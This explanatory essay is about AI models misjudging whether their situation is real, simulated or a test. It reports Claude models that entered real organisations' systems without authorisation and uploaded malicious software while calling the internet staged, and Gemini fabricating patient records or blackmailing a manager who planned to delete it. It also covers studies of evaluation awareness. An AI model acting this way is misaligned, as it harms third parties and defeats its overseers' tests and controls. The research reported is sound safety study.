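Some readers objected that the oracle could not know what its simulators wanted. Humans who had won the war might be running simulations to push oracles the other way. If the two groups cancelled out, making the simulated figure 50% for both options, the oracle would report 54.5% for war and 49% for surrender. Both figures would be wrong, but the options would be in the right order. The writer answered that not everything cancels, because all simulators would want real civilisations to hand power to an AI that served simulators' wishes.

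Another reader thought the story only showed that the oracle was defective, since it was accurate in simulated worlds and terrible in the real one. Someone else suggested building an oracle that aims to give accurate answers to its makers in the unsimulated world. It could think it was probably simulated and still answer as if *s* were zero. Another objection was that a system swayed by this kind of argument would also give in to anyone who threatened it with a terrible enough simulation, so developers would train the tendency out. The writer agreed that ordinary training would not produce the oracle in the story, and expects the argument to have little practical importance for now.

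The speculation about simulators is the weakest part of the argument, but the arithmetic does not depend on it. It requires only that a system be confident its surroundings are unreal and expect unreal surroundings to differ from real ones. Language models have mistaken real surroundings for unreal ones without any theory about alien simulators.

### Refusing to believe the date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's model Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model rejected the date and accused him of trickery. Its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that once the model could check the date, it described itself as suffering from "a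 massive case of temporal shock".

The unlocated system assumes no date, so it can use the right one as soon as somebody supplies it, but Gemini 3 already assumed a date and rejected the right one as a trick. The mistake is understandable because nobody could yet have reported on the events of 2025 when Google collected the training data. Any text about those events was a forecast, fiction or an error, so a model that learned to treat such text as invented would have been right throughout its training.

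*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3, when asked to edit a non-fiction newsletter about recent events in AI, decided in its reasoning to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It then improved the flow and clarity. The model could edit the prose without believing the news, but it would have been a poor choice for checking the facts.

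Gemini could answer questions about the news correctly even when it doubted that the news was real. In February 2026 another user asked it who led the US Department of War. In its reasoning, the model took the articles it found for satire or an alternate reality, but it still gave the correct name. The user found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after a lot of extra reasoning in which it treated the present as a hypothetical. The mistake was harmless here because the hypothetical world matched the real one on the point in question.

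Telling a model the date may correct only part of its behaviour. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's current year in two ways. They asked the model directly, and they gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past verbs, such as "was", with those of present and future verbs, such as "is" and "will". The second estimate was the first year for which the present and future verbs were more likely than the past ones. In chatbot models, both estimates were within a year of the end of the training data. When a prompt stated a different year, the models answered with that year 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses shifted to match it only 1.7% of the time. A model might therefore state the correct year and still tend to write about the previous year as if it had not happened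 yet.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In 2026 several models did real damage while describing their surroundings as simulated or as part of an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and a much fuller analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find hidden information in an invented organisation's systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

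Two of the four models did not take the real systems for simulated ones. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, with nearly the same name as the invented one, but wrongly believed it had permission to access the company's system. When Anthropic paused the run and asked questions, the model said that the company was real in 89% of its replies and that it was authorised to access the system in 75%. It thought the company most likely had an arrangement with the organisers. Anthropic then replayed part of the run with changes. Given further evidence that the company was real, the model acted against it about as often as before (67% of replays, compared with 69%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

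An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also never described its surroundings as simulated. It tried to abandon an impossible task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It then mistook strangers' machines for part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 was right that the organisation in its exercise was invented, but it wrongly concluded that the real internet was invented too. Before uploading malicious software to a public registry, it noted that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then dismissed the concern. According to Anthropic's July account, one reason was that the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. When security companies' automatic scanners installed the software, it took the scanners for scripted actors.

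The model could recognise the evidence it dismissed. When Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described only 1% as signs of the real internet, attributed 72% to the simulation, and said nothing either way about the rest.

The fourth model, an unreleased research model, spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was in a sealed replica. It counted 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the pieces one at a time counted 66%. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. This may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. The model's view of reality affected what it did. It stopped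 every time when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the surroundings were real, and never when the inserted statement was that they were simulated.

It is less clear that a false belief caused Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, with output that looked more obviously real. In 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, the model said the target might be real, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

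Mythos 5 only partly believed that it was in a simulation, since its statements about its surroundings had so little effect on its actions. It may also have used the claim as an excuse to continue. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described them as private notes, compared with 13% otherwise. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when asked why it was going ahead anyway. Interpretability tools also showed hints of unstated doubt, though Anthropic regards these as weak evidence.

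In July, Anthropic wrote that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. It suggests that, because so many training environments are simulations, models may lean towards "simulated" when they are unsure. If so, the error resembles Gemini's about the date, since both models carried over a rule that had usually been right in training. Anthropic is also concerned about models reasoning from "this is simulated" to "so harmful actions are acceptable", because a model may not be able to tell reliably whether a situation is real.

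To test newer models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution was off limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the results may not predict what they would do to real systems.

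### Suspecting a test

Models often suspect that a conversation is a test, and they are often right. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reassurance only partly removes the suspicion. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were dealing with real users still put the chance that they were being tested at 15% to 55%.

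A model's statements about being tested are a poor guide to what it represents internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) fitted probes to six open models and could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it suspected a test. The prompts that the probes scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to make a model mention being tested. The researchers also pushed the internal activity of four models towards the "test" side, which generally made them talk about being tested more. The experiment measured only this talk, so it doesn't show whether the models also became more honest.

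Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemini tasks that tempted it to act unethically, such as by inventing missing patient records to pass an audit or blackmailing a manager who was about to delete it. In runs where Gemini's reasoning clearly showed that it thought the situation was contrived, it acted unethically almost as often as it did overall. Among these runs, it behaved better than usual when it thought it was facing a trap or a safety test, but worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing along with a simulation.

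We would expect this from the war calculation, where the oracle's answer depended on what it expected of the simulation as well as on how sure it was of being in one. However, Google DeepMind did not show that Gemini's view of the situation caused its behaviour. The model might have chosen an action first and then described the situation to fit it, as Mythos 5 may have done.

In a fraud study, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (November 2026), Squire had ten models play a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, a common scam. In 90 of the 934 conversations where Squire could read the seller's reasoning, the seller suspected that the situation was staged. One clue was a payment address ending in "example.com". Two models can act very differently under this suspicion, but the models that had it mostly refused to play the seller. Squire therefore thinks it may have made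 the models look slightly safer than they are.

Squire's counts don't fit that explanation well. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 accounted for 70 of the 90 suspicious conversations, but they played the seller in 220 of their 240 conversations, so they must have gone along with the role in at least 50 of the suspicious ones. When Opus played the seller, it usually agreed that the buyer could wait to pay until the furniture arrived, and it took money in advance in only 22% of conversations, compared with 93% for Kimi.
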